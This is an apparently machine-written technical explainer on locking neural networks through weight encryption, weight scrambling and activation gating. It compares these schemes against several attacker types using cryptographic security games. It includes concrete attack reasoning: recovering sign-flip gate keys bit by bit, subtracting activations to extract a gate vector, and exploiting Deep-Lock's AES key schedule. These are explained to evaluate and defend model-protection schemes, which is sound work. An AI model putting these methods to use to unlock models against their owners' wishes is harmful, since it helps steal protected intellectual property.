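# Weight encryption and activation gating as ways to restrict who can run a neural network

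## Where a lock can sit in a neural network, and whom it must stop

Weight encryption and activation gating are two ways for the owner of a neural network to control who can run it. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts over many examples until the program gives good answers. A company that has paid for the training may want to put the network on customers' phones, on their servers or inside a chip, but have it work only for people who hold a key. Weight encryption makes the weights unreadable without the key. Activation gating leaves them readable but changes the network's arithmetic so that it produces the right answers only when the key is used. How well either method works depends on what access an attacker already has, which can range from a login to control of the machine itself.

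### Weights, layers and activations

A neural network's neurons are arranged in layers. According to Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, each neuron works in two steps. It multiplies each incoming value by a weight and adds up the products, then passes the sum through an activation function. ReLU, a common activation function, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Most neurons also add a constant, called the bias, to the sum. Training sets the biases along with the weights, and for locking a model they can count as weights too.

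An activation is any internal value a network computes while processing an input. The last layer produces raw scores, called logits, which software compares with each other or with a cut-off to choose an answer. Inference means running a trained network on a new input. During inference, the weights are stored in a file and stay the same across inputs, while activations change with every input and exist only in the computer's memory, usually for a fraction of a second.

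A network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two neurons in its middle ("hidden") layer is small enough to check by hand:

- Neuron 1 computes z1 = x1 − x2, and ReLU turns z1 into h1.
- Neuron 2 computes z2 = x1 + x2 − 2, and ReLU turns z2 into h2.
- The output is 3h1 − h2.

For the input (2, 1), both z1 and z2 equal 1. ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output is 3 − 1 = 2. Suppose the owner reads any output above zero as class A and everything else as class B, so (2, 1) belongs to class A. For the input (4, 3), the sums are 1 and 5, and the output is 3 − 5 = −2, which is class B. The model has nine numbers in total, because the two hidden neurons and the output each have two weights and a bias. Two of the three biases are zero. A large language model's file holds the same kind of numbers, but billions of them.

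### Why control ends when the file leaves

As long as a model stays on its owner's servers, customers only send inputs and receive outputs. The owner can turn a customer away, limit the number of requests, keep records, and replace a faulty version for everybody at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out a scale of access that runs from models no outsider can use, through apps and programming interfaces, to weights anyone can download. Once people have downloaded the weights, they can run the model on their own computers, study it, pass it on, and fine-tune it, which means training it further, usually on a small set of examples. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, described such models as ones "you just get to take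 home and do whatever you want with". Hosting sites can take a file down, which puts off casual users but doesn't remove copies people have already saved, and the developer cannot make anyone install a correction.

A model inside a phone app is in much the same position as one that developers release on purpose, whatever its licence forbids, because the file sits on the customer's hardware. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* that a dishonest recipient of a full working copy can keep running it, resell it or build it into another product, with no loss of quality.

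Theft from the owner's servers also gives an outsider the weights file. A study by the research institute RAND and a co-author from the security company Irregular distinguished 38 ways of attacking stored weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, and considered attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. But as of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. Losing the file is therefore a risk to guard against when a model stays on its owner's servers, whereas a lock on a shipped model must be designed on the assumption that someone else has the file from the first day.

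### Three places for a lock

A lock restricts who can use a model. *ActiveGuard* (2021), an early scheme of this type, aims to give authorised users high accuracy and everyone else low accuracy. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Turn Passive to Active*, call this active protection and include in it the management of users' identities, so that an owner can tell one customer from another. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models* (2020) distinguishes restricting use from watermarking, which leaves a model usable by anybody but hides a mark in it so that the owner can prove ownership after piracy. Protecting users' data is a separate task, which keeps a customer's inputs from whoever runs the model.

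The most familiar place for a lock is the stored file. Weight encryption scrambles the weights with a standard cipher, so the file is unreadable without the key. Decrypting it restores the original weights exactly, so the model loses no accuracy. However, the weights must be unencrypted somewhere while the model runs, because an ordinary processor cannot multiply by a number it has only in encrypted form. Some systems therefore release the key only after attestation, a signed hardware report of what the receiving machine is running.

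A designer can also use weight scrambling, which makes a secret, reversible change to the values of some or all of the weights but leaves the file in its usual format. *Deep-Lock* (2020) puts the weights through a substitution table, using many keys derived from one master key. Ordinary software can still load and run the locked network, but the answers are random. Wang and colleagues change far fewer weights. They choose weights on which the network's accuracy depends heavily, so setting a few to zero is enough to make it much less accurate. Their key lists the position and original value of each of these weights, and unlocking writes the values back.

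Both schemes use the vocabulary of cryptography, and Deep-Lock also uses some of its components. The security analysis behind a standard cipher does not apply to either scheme, because it covers a complete procedure and not its separate parts. Wang and colleagues explain in a footnote that by "key" they mean a way of controlling use, not a cryptographic key.

An activation gate leaves the weights readable for good and makes the activations depend on the key. In Yan (2026), in *SpanKey*, the gate takes the values h that leave a layer and adds a secret vector k to them:

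h′ = h + γk

Here γ sets the strength of the disturbance. In another version, the gate multiplies each value by a factor that depends on k. Training then adapts the network to vectors from one secret family, with the aim that any other vector, or none, will spoil the output. A gate can also sit at either end of the network. *ActiveGuard* has a control layer at the very end, and some schemes train a network on inputs altered with a secret key, so that a user must alter every new input in the same way. Wherever the gate sits, the key must be applied at each inference, whereas software that unscrambles a model needs the key only once, when the model loads.

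Two further techniques protect a model while it runs. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor whose memory is meant to be inaccessible to the rest of the machine and to the machine's owner. Computing on encrypted data runs the network on numbers that the computer never decrypts. Yan presents the gate as a lightweight alternative to such methods, which add delay and require complicated protocols and key management. Yan does not claim that the gate is cryptographically secure.

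Wang and colleagues argue that a lock inside the model and a trusted execution environment complement each other, because the hardware protects only the running model and a working copy can still leave it. This is true of an unencrypted copy, but an encrypted copy is as useless outside the hardware as the original encrypted file. The argument is therefore strongest where an owner has to give customers readable weights, for example because the customers want to adapt the model themselves.

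### Five attackers

Whether a lock works is a question about a particular person with particular means. Five cases cover most of what researchers have tested, in rough order of strength:

- A query-only attacker can send inputs and see outputs, and has no copy of the weights.
- A file holder has the stored model file but not the key.
- A file holder with some labelled data also has inputs paired with the right answers, such as a few hundred photographs and the names of what they show.
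- A file holder who can query an authorised copy has the locked file and can also put questions to a working copy with the right key inside, such as a device bought in a shop.
- A machine owner controls the computer on which the unlocked model runs, and can read its memory or halt it between two steps.

The order is rough because the query-only attacker and the file holder have different things. Someone who has only an encrypted file cannot get any answers from the model, while a query-only attacker can get correct ones. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists distillation and model extraction among the threats to a model's owner. In distillation, the attacker collects a model's outputs and trains a new model to imitate them. Locking the file does not prevent this, because the attacker never needs the file. The owner has to rely on limiting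 and monitoring queries.

Someone who holds the model file can use labelled data to fine-tune the model and to measure whether a change has improved it. Lock designers accept that attackers will have some. Yan assumes the attacker has the leaked weights and a small number of labelled examples like those the model was trained on. Wang and colleagues assume a limited amount of such data plus computing power, and let the attacker fine-tune, prune or distil the locked model freely. Neither tries to stop a machine owner who can reach the key. Wang and colleagues rely on trusted hardware to protect the key and exclude attacks on that hardware, and Yan assumes the key stays secret.

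That exclusion is large for a model on a phone, because the phone's owner is the ordinary customer. Paying customers may also attack by working together. The survey *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Models* warns that a scheme that cannot tell its authorised users apart is vulnerable to dishonest users who pool what they have.

A lock should withstand all five attackers even if they know everything about it except the key. The Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs published this principle in 1883, in a treatise on military ciphers. People take software apart, dismantle chips and bribe employees, so the design of a widely used product gets out sooner or later. A leaked key is also easier to replace than a leaked design, which requires building and distributing a new system.

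Kerckhoffs's principle is fairly realistic for neural networks because most industrial systems use published designs, as Wang and colleagues note when they give their attacker full knowledge of the architecture. Yan is less strict and keeps secret not only the key but also the strength of the disturbance and the layers where it enters. A test that follows the principle would give the attacker the strength and the layers and withhold only the key.

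### Locking the two-neuron network

The small network shows what these attackers can do. Suppose the owner stores neuron 1 with its signs reversed, as −x1 + x2, and changes nothing else. The key has one bit for each hidden neuron. A bit of 1 makes the processor reverse the sign of that neuron's sum before ReLU, and a bit of 0 leaves the sum as it is. The right key is therefore 10, with 1 for neuron 1 and 0 for neuron 2.

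With this key, the input (2, 1) gives −1 at neuron 1, the processor flips it to 1, and the output is 2 as before. Without the key, ReLU turns the −1 into 0 and the output is 0 − 1 = −1, so this one-bit lock changes the input's classification from A to B. HPNN, a scheme that keeps its key in trusted hardware, gates whole networks with sign flips like this one.

The same lock could work as a scramble. Software could use the key once to store neuron 1 as x1 − x2 again, and then run the network normally. The result is the same because −(−x1 + x2) = x1 − x2, but only the scramble puts the correct weights in memory.

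A file holder who opens the gated model sees all nine numbers. Seven of them are exactly right, and the other two have the wrong sign. By Kerckhoffs's principle the file holder also knows that each hidden neuron has a key bit, which leaves four keys to try:

| Key | Output for (2, 1) | Class | Output for (4, 3) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | −1 | B | −5 | B |
| 10 | 2 | A | −2 | B |
| 01 | 0 | B | 0 | B |
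| 11 | 3 | A | 3 | A |

Without more information, the file holder cannot tell which row is right, but two labelled examples are enough to identify it. If (2, 1) belongs to class A and (4, 3) to class B, only the key 10 fits. If the attacker can query an authorised copy that returns its raw score, one query is enough, because the four keys give four different outputs for (2, 1). If the copy returns only the class, the attacker needs to query both inputs. The strength of the lock therefore depends partly on how much a working copy reveals in each answer.

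Trying every key quickly becomes impossible as hidden neurons are added. A network with 100 hidden neurons and one bit for each has 2^100 keys, about 10^30. But a file holder can work on the bits separately, because each bit acts on its own neuron and every weight can be inspected and changed. In the table, the key 11 has the wrong bit for neuron 2 but still gives neuron 1 its correct value.

If the owner instead encrypts all nine numbers with a standard cipher, the file holder has 36 bytes of apparent noise, at four bytes per number, perhaps plus a few bytes that the cipher adds. The file's length reveals roughly how many weights there are but nothing about their values, so the file holder has no network to run and cannot draw up a table. Decrypting with a key that has one wrong bit turns all nine numbers into nonsense, rather than producing a network with one wrong neuron. Labelled examples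 do not help the file holder decrypt the file. They can be used to train a new network from scratch, but that does not require the file. Access to an authorised copy adds only what an attacker limited to queries would have anyway.

The machine owner can defeat both versions. In the gated network, they can read the key bit from memory or infer it by watching the sum at neuron 1 change from −1 to 1. In the encrypted network, they can copy all nine weights once the software has decrypted them. If the customer's own computer runs the model, the model's owner needs a trusted execution environment, or some way of computing on encrypted data, to keep the customer from seeing the decrypted weights.

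## What theory guarantees for encrypted weights and does not guarantee for a gate

Someone who opens the file of the two-neuron network can read seven of its nine numbers correctly if the network is gated, but learns nothing usable if it is encrypted. Cryptographers can state the security of the encrypted version as a theorem. They define a game between an attacker and a defender, and call a cipher secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can win noticeably more often than by guessing. A similar game can be defined for a gate, but no published gate appears to have been proven secure in this sense.

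### The encryption game

The standard game has four steps:

1. The defender picks a secret key at random.
2. The attacker chooses two files of equal length and hands over both.
3. The defender tosses a coin to pick one of the files, encrypts it and returns the result.
4. The attacker guesses which file it was.

Along the way, the attacker may ask the defender to encrypt any other files and study the results. Pure guessing is right half the time, so cryptographers measure success by the attacker's advantage:

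advantage = 2 × |probability of a right guess − 1/2|

The advantage is 0 for an attacker who guesses at random and 1 for an attacker who is always right. The definition allows an advantage too small to matter, because an attacker could find the key by luck. The files must have equal length because encryption does not hide length.

Letting the attacker choose the files makes the guarantee stronger. A rival may know a network's architecture, own last year's version and have a good idea of most of the weights. None of this helps break the encryption, because the attacker in the game knows both files completely and still cannot tell which one was encrypted. Under an equivalent definition, which Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed in 1982, an attacker cannot feasibly learn anything from the encrypted file about its contents except their length.

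AES-256-GCM, a common choice for stored files, is built on AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), a cipher that turns one 16-byte block into another under a 256-bit key. GCM, the method of applying AES to a whole file, encrypts a running counter and combines the resulting stream of random-looking bytes with the file bit by bit. It also computes a tag that exposes tampering. The counter needs a new starting value for every file encrypted with the same key. If an owner encrypts two releases of a model with the same key and starting value, anyone with both encrypted files can combine them to cancel out the stream and see which weights changed.

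GCM's security theorem assumes that nobody can tell AES under a random key from a random shuffling of all possible blocks. If that holds, an attacker's advantage against correctly used GCM is tiny. The assumption is unproven, and the evidence for it is that cryptographers have attacked AES since before its adoption in 2001 and have not broken it.

That record now includes attacks by AI. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's model Claude Mythos Preview made the best earlier attack on a weakened version of AES-128 200 to 800 times faster. The weakened version uses 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds of scrambling. The full cipher remains unbroken, and even the attack on the weakened version requires the defender to encrypt about 2^105 blocks of the attacker's choosing, whereas a one-terabyte weight file contains about 2^36 blocks.

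In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but they called for a faster move to the new post-quantum standards, which replace methods for exchanging keys and signing messages but not AES. Weight encryption can still depend on the older methods, because an owner often needs one to send a customer the key to the file. Someone who records that exchange and later breaks it gets the key without attacking AES.

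### Where the cipher's guarantee ends

In the security game, the defender never reveals the key. If a company puts the key in the same phone app as the encrypted model, the theorem no longer applies to anyone who can reverse-engineer the app.

The theorem also does not cover decrypting the file to run the model. After the software decrypts it, the theorem still holds for the encrypted file on disk, but a machine owner who can copy the weights from memory no longer needs that file.

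The security game also gives the attacker no working model to query, and even a perfect cipher would not make distillation harder. The guarantee therefore protects the model's owner from someone who has the encrypted file without the key, but not from someone who can only query the model or someone who owns the machine it runs on.

### A matching game for a gate

A gate leaves the weights readable, so the useful question is whether an attacker who has them does better than one who trains a network without them, not whether an attacker can distinguish two files. The comparison is necessary because someone with enough labelled examples can train a decent network without stealing anything.

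The matching game therefore has two players with the same computing budget. The file holder gets the stored parameters, the gate's code, q queries to an authorised copy and n labelled examples. The outsider gets all of these except the parameters. Each player produces a model, and the defender measures its accuracy on new inputs:

gain = file holder's accuracy − best outsider's accuracy

The gate is secure for a given q, n and computing budget if no file holder can achieve more than a negligible gain. A designer has to state these limits because generous ones can make the definition too easy to meet. With a million queries, the outsider may copy the model almost perfectly, leaving little room for a gain. With no queries and no examples, a secure gate should limit the file holder to the accuracy of guessing.

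An encrypted weight file passes this test. To prove it, suppose some file holder gained from an encrypted file. A player in the encryption game could then submit two files, the real weights and an equally long file of zeros, and give the encrypted file that came back to the file holder. The player knows the real weights, so it can use them to answer the file holder's queries. At the end, the player tries the file holder's model on one new example and guesses "real weights" if the model is right and "zeros" if it is wrong.

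A file holder with encrypted zeros does no better than an outsider. The player therefore guesses "real weights" more often when the file contains the encrypted real weights than when it contains encrypted zeros, and the difference is at least as large as the gain. A secure cipher allows only a negligible difference, so the gain must also be negligible.

This argument fails for a gate because the weights are readable, so the file holder would notice at once if zeros replaced them. A designer would need a different proof, and the published work offers other kinds of support. Yan proves three propositions about the gate in *SpanKey* but calls them diagnostics, "not a security theorem". The valid keys are the combinations of m secret vectors, each with d entries. By the first proposition, if a wrong key is drawn at random from all vectors with d entries, on average a fraction 1 − m/d of its squared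 length lies outside the space of valid keys. For m = 8 and d = 3,000, that is 99.7%.

A random wrong key looks very different from a valid one, but the difference may not affect the network's output. Yan's second proposition estimates the effect by approximating the network with a linear function. Let M be the lead of the right class over a rival, and s the typical change in that lead under a random wrong key. The chance that the rival overtakes is Φ(−M/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With M = 2, the chance is 42% if s = 10 but only 2% if s = 1. Training can make s small, and then a wrong key barely reduces accuracy. Even a large s protects only against random keys, and an attacker can choose keys carefully or change the weights.

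Yan's own test shows that the gate fails the matching game. A file holder with 50 labelled images of handwritten digits and no queries fine-tuned the gated network to 97.9% accuracy. A new network trained on the same images without the gated network's parameters reached 64.8%.

Wang and colleagues give formal conditions for their weight scramble. The model must work badly without the key and recover fully with it, and the key must cover as few weights as possible. These conditions compare the locked model with the unlocked one but don't limit how good a model an attacker could make from the locked file. Keeping the key short may even help the attacker, since most weights then fall outside it and are stored with their correct, readable values.

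### Key length and attack work

A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, about 3.4 × 10^38, but this number measures the attacker's work only if the attacker has no faster method than trying whole keys one at a time.

An attacker who can test each bit of a 128-bit key separately needs only about 128 tests. Similarly, a bicycle lock with four ten-digit wheels has 10,000 combinations, but a thief needs at most 40 tries if each wheel clicks at its correct digit. AES doesn't allow bits to be tested separately, because a key with even one wrong bit decrypts the whole file to nonsense.

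In a sign-flipping gate, a key with one wrong bit out of 128 spoils only one neuron, and the network may still answer most questions correctly. An attacker with labelled examples can start from a random key, change one bit at a time and keep the changes that raise accuracy.

This does not always succeed, because one neuron may change accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point, too little to detect with a hundred examples, and the right choice for one bit may depend on the others. Finding the key for a particular gate takes somewhere between 128 and 2^128 tests, and knowing the key's length is not enough to tell how many.

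Experiments can narrow the range of estimates for how much work an attack takes. *LLA* (2025), a scheme for locking neurons in language models, let an attacker query a working copy and use its raw scores to search for the key, and longer keys left the attacker with a worse model. This is useful evidence that longer keys help against that search method, but a better method could reduce the work without any change to the key.

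Some gates also accept many different keys. In Yan's gate, every combination of the secret vectors is a valid key, so there are infinitely many keys. An attacker who learns the vectors needs only one combination, so the secret that matters is the set of vectors. A single random combination gave 99.2% accuracy on handwritten digits, and searching through 300 combinations improved this only to 99.3%.

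Key length can be a poor measure of security in mainstream cryptography as well. Cryptographers thought that recovering a key from a small version of HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, would take about 2^64 steps. Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that takes about 2^38 steps, according to Anthropic, which is about 67 million times fewer for keys of the same length.

AES encryption is only as strong as the method used to generate its key. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024) describes one method that encrypts the parameters with AES and derives the key by hashing a fingerprint of the device. The hash has 256 bits, but if the fingerprint can take only a million values, an attacker has only a million keys to try. Key stretching slows each attempt by making the key deliberately slow to derive. At one second per attempt, a million attempts still take less than 12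 days on one computer.

The same scheme also makes it harder for an attacker to recognise the right key. Decrypting ordinary weights with a wrong key tends to give absurd numbers, which the attacker can reject immediately. The scheme converts the weights to evenly spread values before encryption and reverses the conversion after decryption, so every key produces plausible-looking weights. The attacker then has to test each candidate network by running it on data. With GCM, an attacker can use the tag to check a key immediately, but this does no harm if the key is 256 bits long and truly random, because there are far too many keys to try.

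An attacker may also not need the key. In the digits experiment, the attacker never looked for Yan's secret vectors. Most of the gated network already turned images into useful features, so the attacker only had to add and train a new final layer. A longer key would not have prevented this, because those features would still have been in the file.

### What would turn a gate into a guarantee

To give a gate a guarantee like the cipher's, a designer would have to hide the weights as well as the key. Going further than the cipher would require keeping the weights hidden while the network runs, which is what program obfuscation aims to do. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, explains in *Obfuscation* (2026) that it converts a program into a version that anyone can run on ordinary inputs to get the same outputs, while its internal workings stay hidden. An obfuscated network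 could check a key and compute an answer without revealing either the key or the weights.

Ideally, having the obfuscated program would be no more useful than being able to query it. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can achieve this for every program. Their proof uses two programs that share two long secret numbers, a and b. Program C returns b when its input is a, and 0 otherwise. Program D takes another program as input, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b.

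Someone who can only send queries to C will almost never try the input a, so to them C looks like a program that always returns 0. But someone with C's code, however well disguised, can feed it to D and get a 1, and so learn something they could not learn from queries. Barak and colleagues combined C and D into a single program that no method can hide perfectly. Their theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but it does not show that a neural network is impossible to hide.

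Cryptographers then turned to indistinguishability obfuscation, which requires only that nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that have the same size and always give the same outputs. This is enough to lock a network. Suppose a program stores a 256-bit value that a generator computed from a 128-bit key, and runs the network only for a user whose key gives the same value. An attacker without the key cannot tell the stored value from a random one. If the value were random, almost certainly no 128-bit key would give it, so the program would refuse every user. It would then behave like a program of the same size that contains no network and refuses every user, so nobody could tell their obfuscated versions apart. Without the key, an attacker therefore cannot tell the obfuscated program that contains the locked network from one that contains no network.

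In 2017 Rishab Goyal, Venkata Koppula and Brent Waters, and separately Daniel Wichs and Giorgos Zirdelis, found a more direct way to build such locks. Their method, called lockable or compute-and-compare obfuscation, protects a program that runs a computation on the user's input, compares the result with a secret value, and releases a stored message if the two match. As long as the attacker cannot predict the secret value, the obfuscated program reveals neither the computation nor the message.

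The message could be a model's weights or the key to an encrypted weight file. An ordinary gate lacks this property because its weights are stored in readable form. Once a user supplies the right value, the full message is revealed and the protection ends, as with ordinary encryption. If the computation just outputs what the user typed, the result does the same job as encrypting the weights under that value.

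Only general obfuscation would keep the network hidden from someone who has the key, and it is far from practical. In *Obfuscation (Part II)*, Buterin (2026) estimates that the mainstream constructions would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to run. A newer design, diamond iO, is much faster but still infeasible, and it relies on less tested assumptions. Obfuscation also would not stop a paying customer from giving away both the program and its key because, as Buterin points out, an obfuscated program can still be copied.

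### Computing on weights that stay hidden

Homomorphic encryption already protects weights during use, though it is far slower than ordinary inference. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Decrypting the result gives the same answer as doing the arithmetic on the original numbers. A customer's machine could compute 3h1 − h2 in the small network without learning that the first weight is 3. ReLU is neither a sum nor a product, so designers usually replace it with a formula made of sums and products.

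The machine produces an encrypted answer. A customer with the key to decrypt it could also decrypt the weights, so the owner has to keep the key and decrypt every answer. The owner must also check that the customer has sent an answer to decrypt, not one of the encrypted weights. Diamond iO tries to work without the owner's help by combining homomorphic encryption with a mechanism that, as Buterin describes it, decrypts a result only if it comes from running the intended computation correctly.

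Multi-party computation splits each weight into shares held by machines under separate control. Two machines could hold a weight of 3 as the shares 58 and 45, which add up to 103 and leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 100. Each share alone is a random number. To multiply the weight by an input of 2, each machine doubles its own share and keeps the remainder, which gives 16 and 90. These add up to 106, which leaves a remainder of 6. Later layers multiply hidden weights by hidden activations, which requires the machines to exchange messages. The weights remain secret as long as the operators do not pool their shares.

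Like AES, these methods rest on assumptions. Efficient homomorphic encryption assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, distinguishes generic lattices from structured ones, whose extra algebraic regularity makes cryptography faster. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that exploits this regularity. According to the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the current post-quantum standards.

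The result is still a reason for caution about homomorphic encryption. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic’s Lattice Papers* reports Buterin's view that the result affects the efficient schemes BFV and CKKS, but not the much slower GSW, which uses generic lattices. Anthropic found no better attack on generic lattices, which CIRG counts as evidence in their favour. The lockable obfuscation of 2017 can also be built on generic lattices.

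### What a gate adds after decryption

Gate designers can reasonably reply that the cipher's proof covers the weights only until they are decrypted, and that computing on encrypted weights is impractical for most owners. If a thief copies the decrypted weights of an ordinary model from memory, the copy works anywhere. If the model also has a gate, and its key is in a separate protected chip, the copy does not yet work properly. Repairing it may take only a few labelled examples, but not every thief will have them or know how to use them.

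With Yan's additive gate, keeping the key in a protected chip is not enough if the values on both sides of the gate, h and h′, pass through ordinary memory. A thief who reads both can subtract one from the other to get the added vector γk. Adding that vector to later inputs opens the gate again, because the network accepts every key in the family. If several layers have gates, the thief needs one subtraction for each.

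An owner can also encrypt a gated model, using a separate random key for the cipher. While the weights are encrypted, anyone who has the file but not the cipher's key has to break the cipher, and the gate adds no protection. Once the weights are decrypted, the gate may slow down a thief who has them but not the gate's key, though only tests can show by how much.

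## Accuracy tests of encrypted and scrambled weights

Designers of weight locks usually measure a network's accuracy twice, once with the right key and once with a wrong key or none. Right-key accuracy shows whether the lock reduces accuracy for authorised users. Wrong-key accuracy should be no better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time on the standard image collections MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 (ten classes each), 1% on CIFAR-100 (a hundred classes) and 0.1% on ImageNet (a thousand classes).

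Almost every published lock comes close to both targets, whether it encrypts the whole file or changes only 23 weights. The scores are similar because the tests assume that whoever holds the file runs the locked model as it is and doesn't try to repair it. How much the file still reveals depends on how each scheme works.

### Encrypting every weight

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* applied AES to all the weights of ResNet18, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 95.4% with the right key, the same as before encryption, and 10% with a wrong key. Shuffling the weights into an order set by the key gave the same two figures. AES also hides how the weights are distributed, whereas a shuffled file still contains every original weight, so anyone who opens it can see the distribution.

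The AES key comes from a fingerprint of the device, which an attacker may be able to guess. The scheme therefore converts the weights to evenly spread values before encryption, so that an attacker cannot tell at a glance that a guess is wrong. It replaces each weight with its rank among all the weights, written as a fraction, so the median weight becomes 0.5 and a weight larger than 90% of the others becomes 0.9. After decryption, it turns the ranks back into weights.

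Calculating the ranks from a bell curve failed because a few unusually large weights got ranks so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounded them to exactly 0 or 1. Reversing the step then turned those weights into infinite values, which broke the model. A look-up table built from the actual weights solved the problem.

How much this step helps depends on the fingerprint. One kind is the number of clock cycles a graphics chip needs for a series of additions. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, and two different Nvidia chips, the RTX 2080Ti and the RTX 8000, produced the same fingerprint. On the small test network, the extra step raised the time per guess from 0.3 to 1.3 seconds, so trying every clock fingerprint would take one processor about 16 days instead of four.

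Another kind of fingerprint reads the state of a chip's memory cells at start-up, which differs between chips because of tiny manufacturing variations. Engineers call such a source a physically unclonable function (PUF). A PUF can supply more than 256 bits, which makes guessing infeasible and ordinary AES sufficient. However, an April 2025 poster for *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* lists the necessary firmware support as missing. The paper itself states that "none of the mechanisms described in this paper on their own provide security".

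The same work proposes "soft locks", which have no secret key. The owner trains the network to be accurate in one form and inaccurate in another that unauthorised hardware would use, such as a different number format or a pruned version with the smallest weights removed. One ResNet18 kept 93% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in its authorised form but fell to 10% when a quarter of its weights were removed. The method failed when the two forms were different 8-bit number formats. The lock lowered accuracy for authorised users by 41 percentage points, leaving it only 6 points higher than for unauthorised users. Even a successful soft lock does not hide the weights, and unauthorised hardware can imitate the authorised form, though it runs more slowly.

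### What *Deep-Lock* takes from AES

*Deep-Lock* also changes every weight, but it uses only two components of AES. It writes a weight w as a string of bits, combines it with that weight's own key k, and passes the result through a substitution table, or S-box:

w′ = Sbox[w ⊕ k]

The symbol ⊕ stands for XOR, which compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. The AES S-box is a table that replaces each of the 256 possible bytes with another. If one byte of a weight is 61 and the key byte is 83, XOR gives 110 and the S-box turns 110 into 159. To unlock the weight, the reverse table turns 159 back into 110, and XOR with 83 restores 61. The individual keys come from a master key through the AES key schedule, which AES uses to derive a separate key for each of its rounds.

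The tests used three small image classifiers, with 86,166 parameters for MNIST, 180,438 for Fashion-MNIST and about 1.25 million for CIFAR-10. The right key restored the original accuracy, while accuracy averaged over 100 random wrong keys was no better than guessing. Fine-tuning the locked networks on a tenth of the training data did not restore it either. *Deep-Lock* presents its use of "established cryptographic constructs" as an advantage over HPNN, the sign-flipping gate.

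*Deep-Lock* uses the key addition and S-box from AES, but these alone do not give it the security of AES. In each round, AES also moves and mixes bytes, so that after two rounds every byte depends on all 16 bytes of the block. AES-128 has ten rounds, while *Deep-Lock* adds a key once, applies the S-box once and does no mixing. Because the S-box is public, anyone with the file can reverse that last step without a key. In the example, this turns 159 back into 110, leaving only the XOR with k to protect the weight.

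XOR alone can be enough, as it is in GCM, if the key bytes are unpredictable. But AES's designers did not intend its key schedule to produce such bytes. In AES-128, anyone who knows four consecutive four-byte words of the schedule can calculate all the others, forwards and backwards. An attacker who knew four neighbouring weights could find their keys by XOR and then calculate the other keys. An attacker could plausibly know these weights, since many companies start from a public model and leave some of its layers unchanged, and some parameters keep a standard starting value such as zero.

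The key schedule is also too short. AES-128 derives 176 bytes from its key, whereas the smallest of the three networks needs about 345,000 bytes at four bytes per parameter. *Deep-Lock* does not specify how to extend the schedule, and the lock's security depends on the method used. Extending it with a proven generator of random-looking bytes would make the scheme a sound cipher, with or without the S-box. Even then, reusing a master key for two versions of a model would reveal which weights had changed.

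A test with 100 random keys would not reveal any of this, because a random key corrupts every weight under *Deep-Lock*, just as it does under full AES. An attacker who exploits the key schedule has no reason to try random keys.

### Binarised networks with a key in the chip

*Efficient and Encrypted Inference using Binarized Neural Networks within In-Memory Computing Architectures* (Rajendran, Deb and Chattopadhyay, 2025) describes a scheme that never decrypts the weights. In a binarised network, every weight and activation is either +1 or −1. Such networks suit chips that multiply numbers inside the memory that holds the weights, and decrypting the weights before each use would lose that advantage. A physical unclonable function (PUF) in the chip generates the key when needed and never stores it.

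Suppose the matrix W holds a layer's weights, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. The key defines D, which flips the signs of some rows, and P, which swaps some rows. The chip stores W* = PDW and changes each input X in the same way, to X* = PDX. Every weight still meets its own input, and flipping both signs leaves their product unchanged:

W*ᵀX* = WᵀX

The layer therefore computes the correct sums even though its weights are scrambled. Because the key acts on the inputs at every inference, the scheme lies between a weight scramble and an activation gate. Other versions flip and swap columns and then correct the neurons' outputs.

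A three-layer network reached 96.74% accuracy on MNIST with the key. Without it, accuracy ranged from 7.66% to 13.3%, depending on the version and on which layers the key covered. Rajendran and colleagues call the method "a very special case of Fully Homomorphic Encryption". As in homomorphic encryption, the chip never restores the weights, but the method protects them only with swaps and sign flips, which preserve much of their structure. For the row version, W*ᵀW* = WᵀW, so anyone who has the file can use the stored matrix to calculate exactly how many weights any two neurons have in common, which a standard cipher would hide.

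### Finding the few weights that matter

Decrypting millions of weights takes time, and some kinds of memory wear out with repeated writing. Several designers have therefore looked for the smallest change that makes a network useless.

The two-neuron network shows why a small change can be enough. For the input (2, 1), the output is 3h1 − h2 = 2. Raising neuron 1's first weight by 0.1 raises z1 by 0.2 and the output by 0.6. The same change to neuron 2's first weight lowers the output by 0.2, so neuron 1's weight has three times as much influence. In a large network, software measures the influence of all the weights at once by calculating the gradient. The gradient contains one number g for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss (a measure of the network's error) rises as that weight increases.

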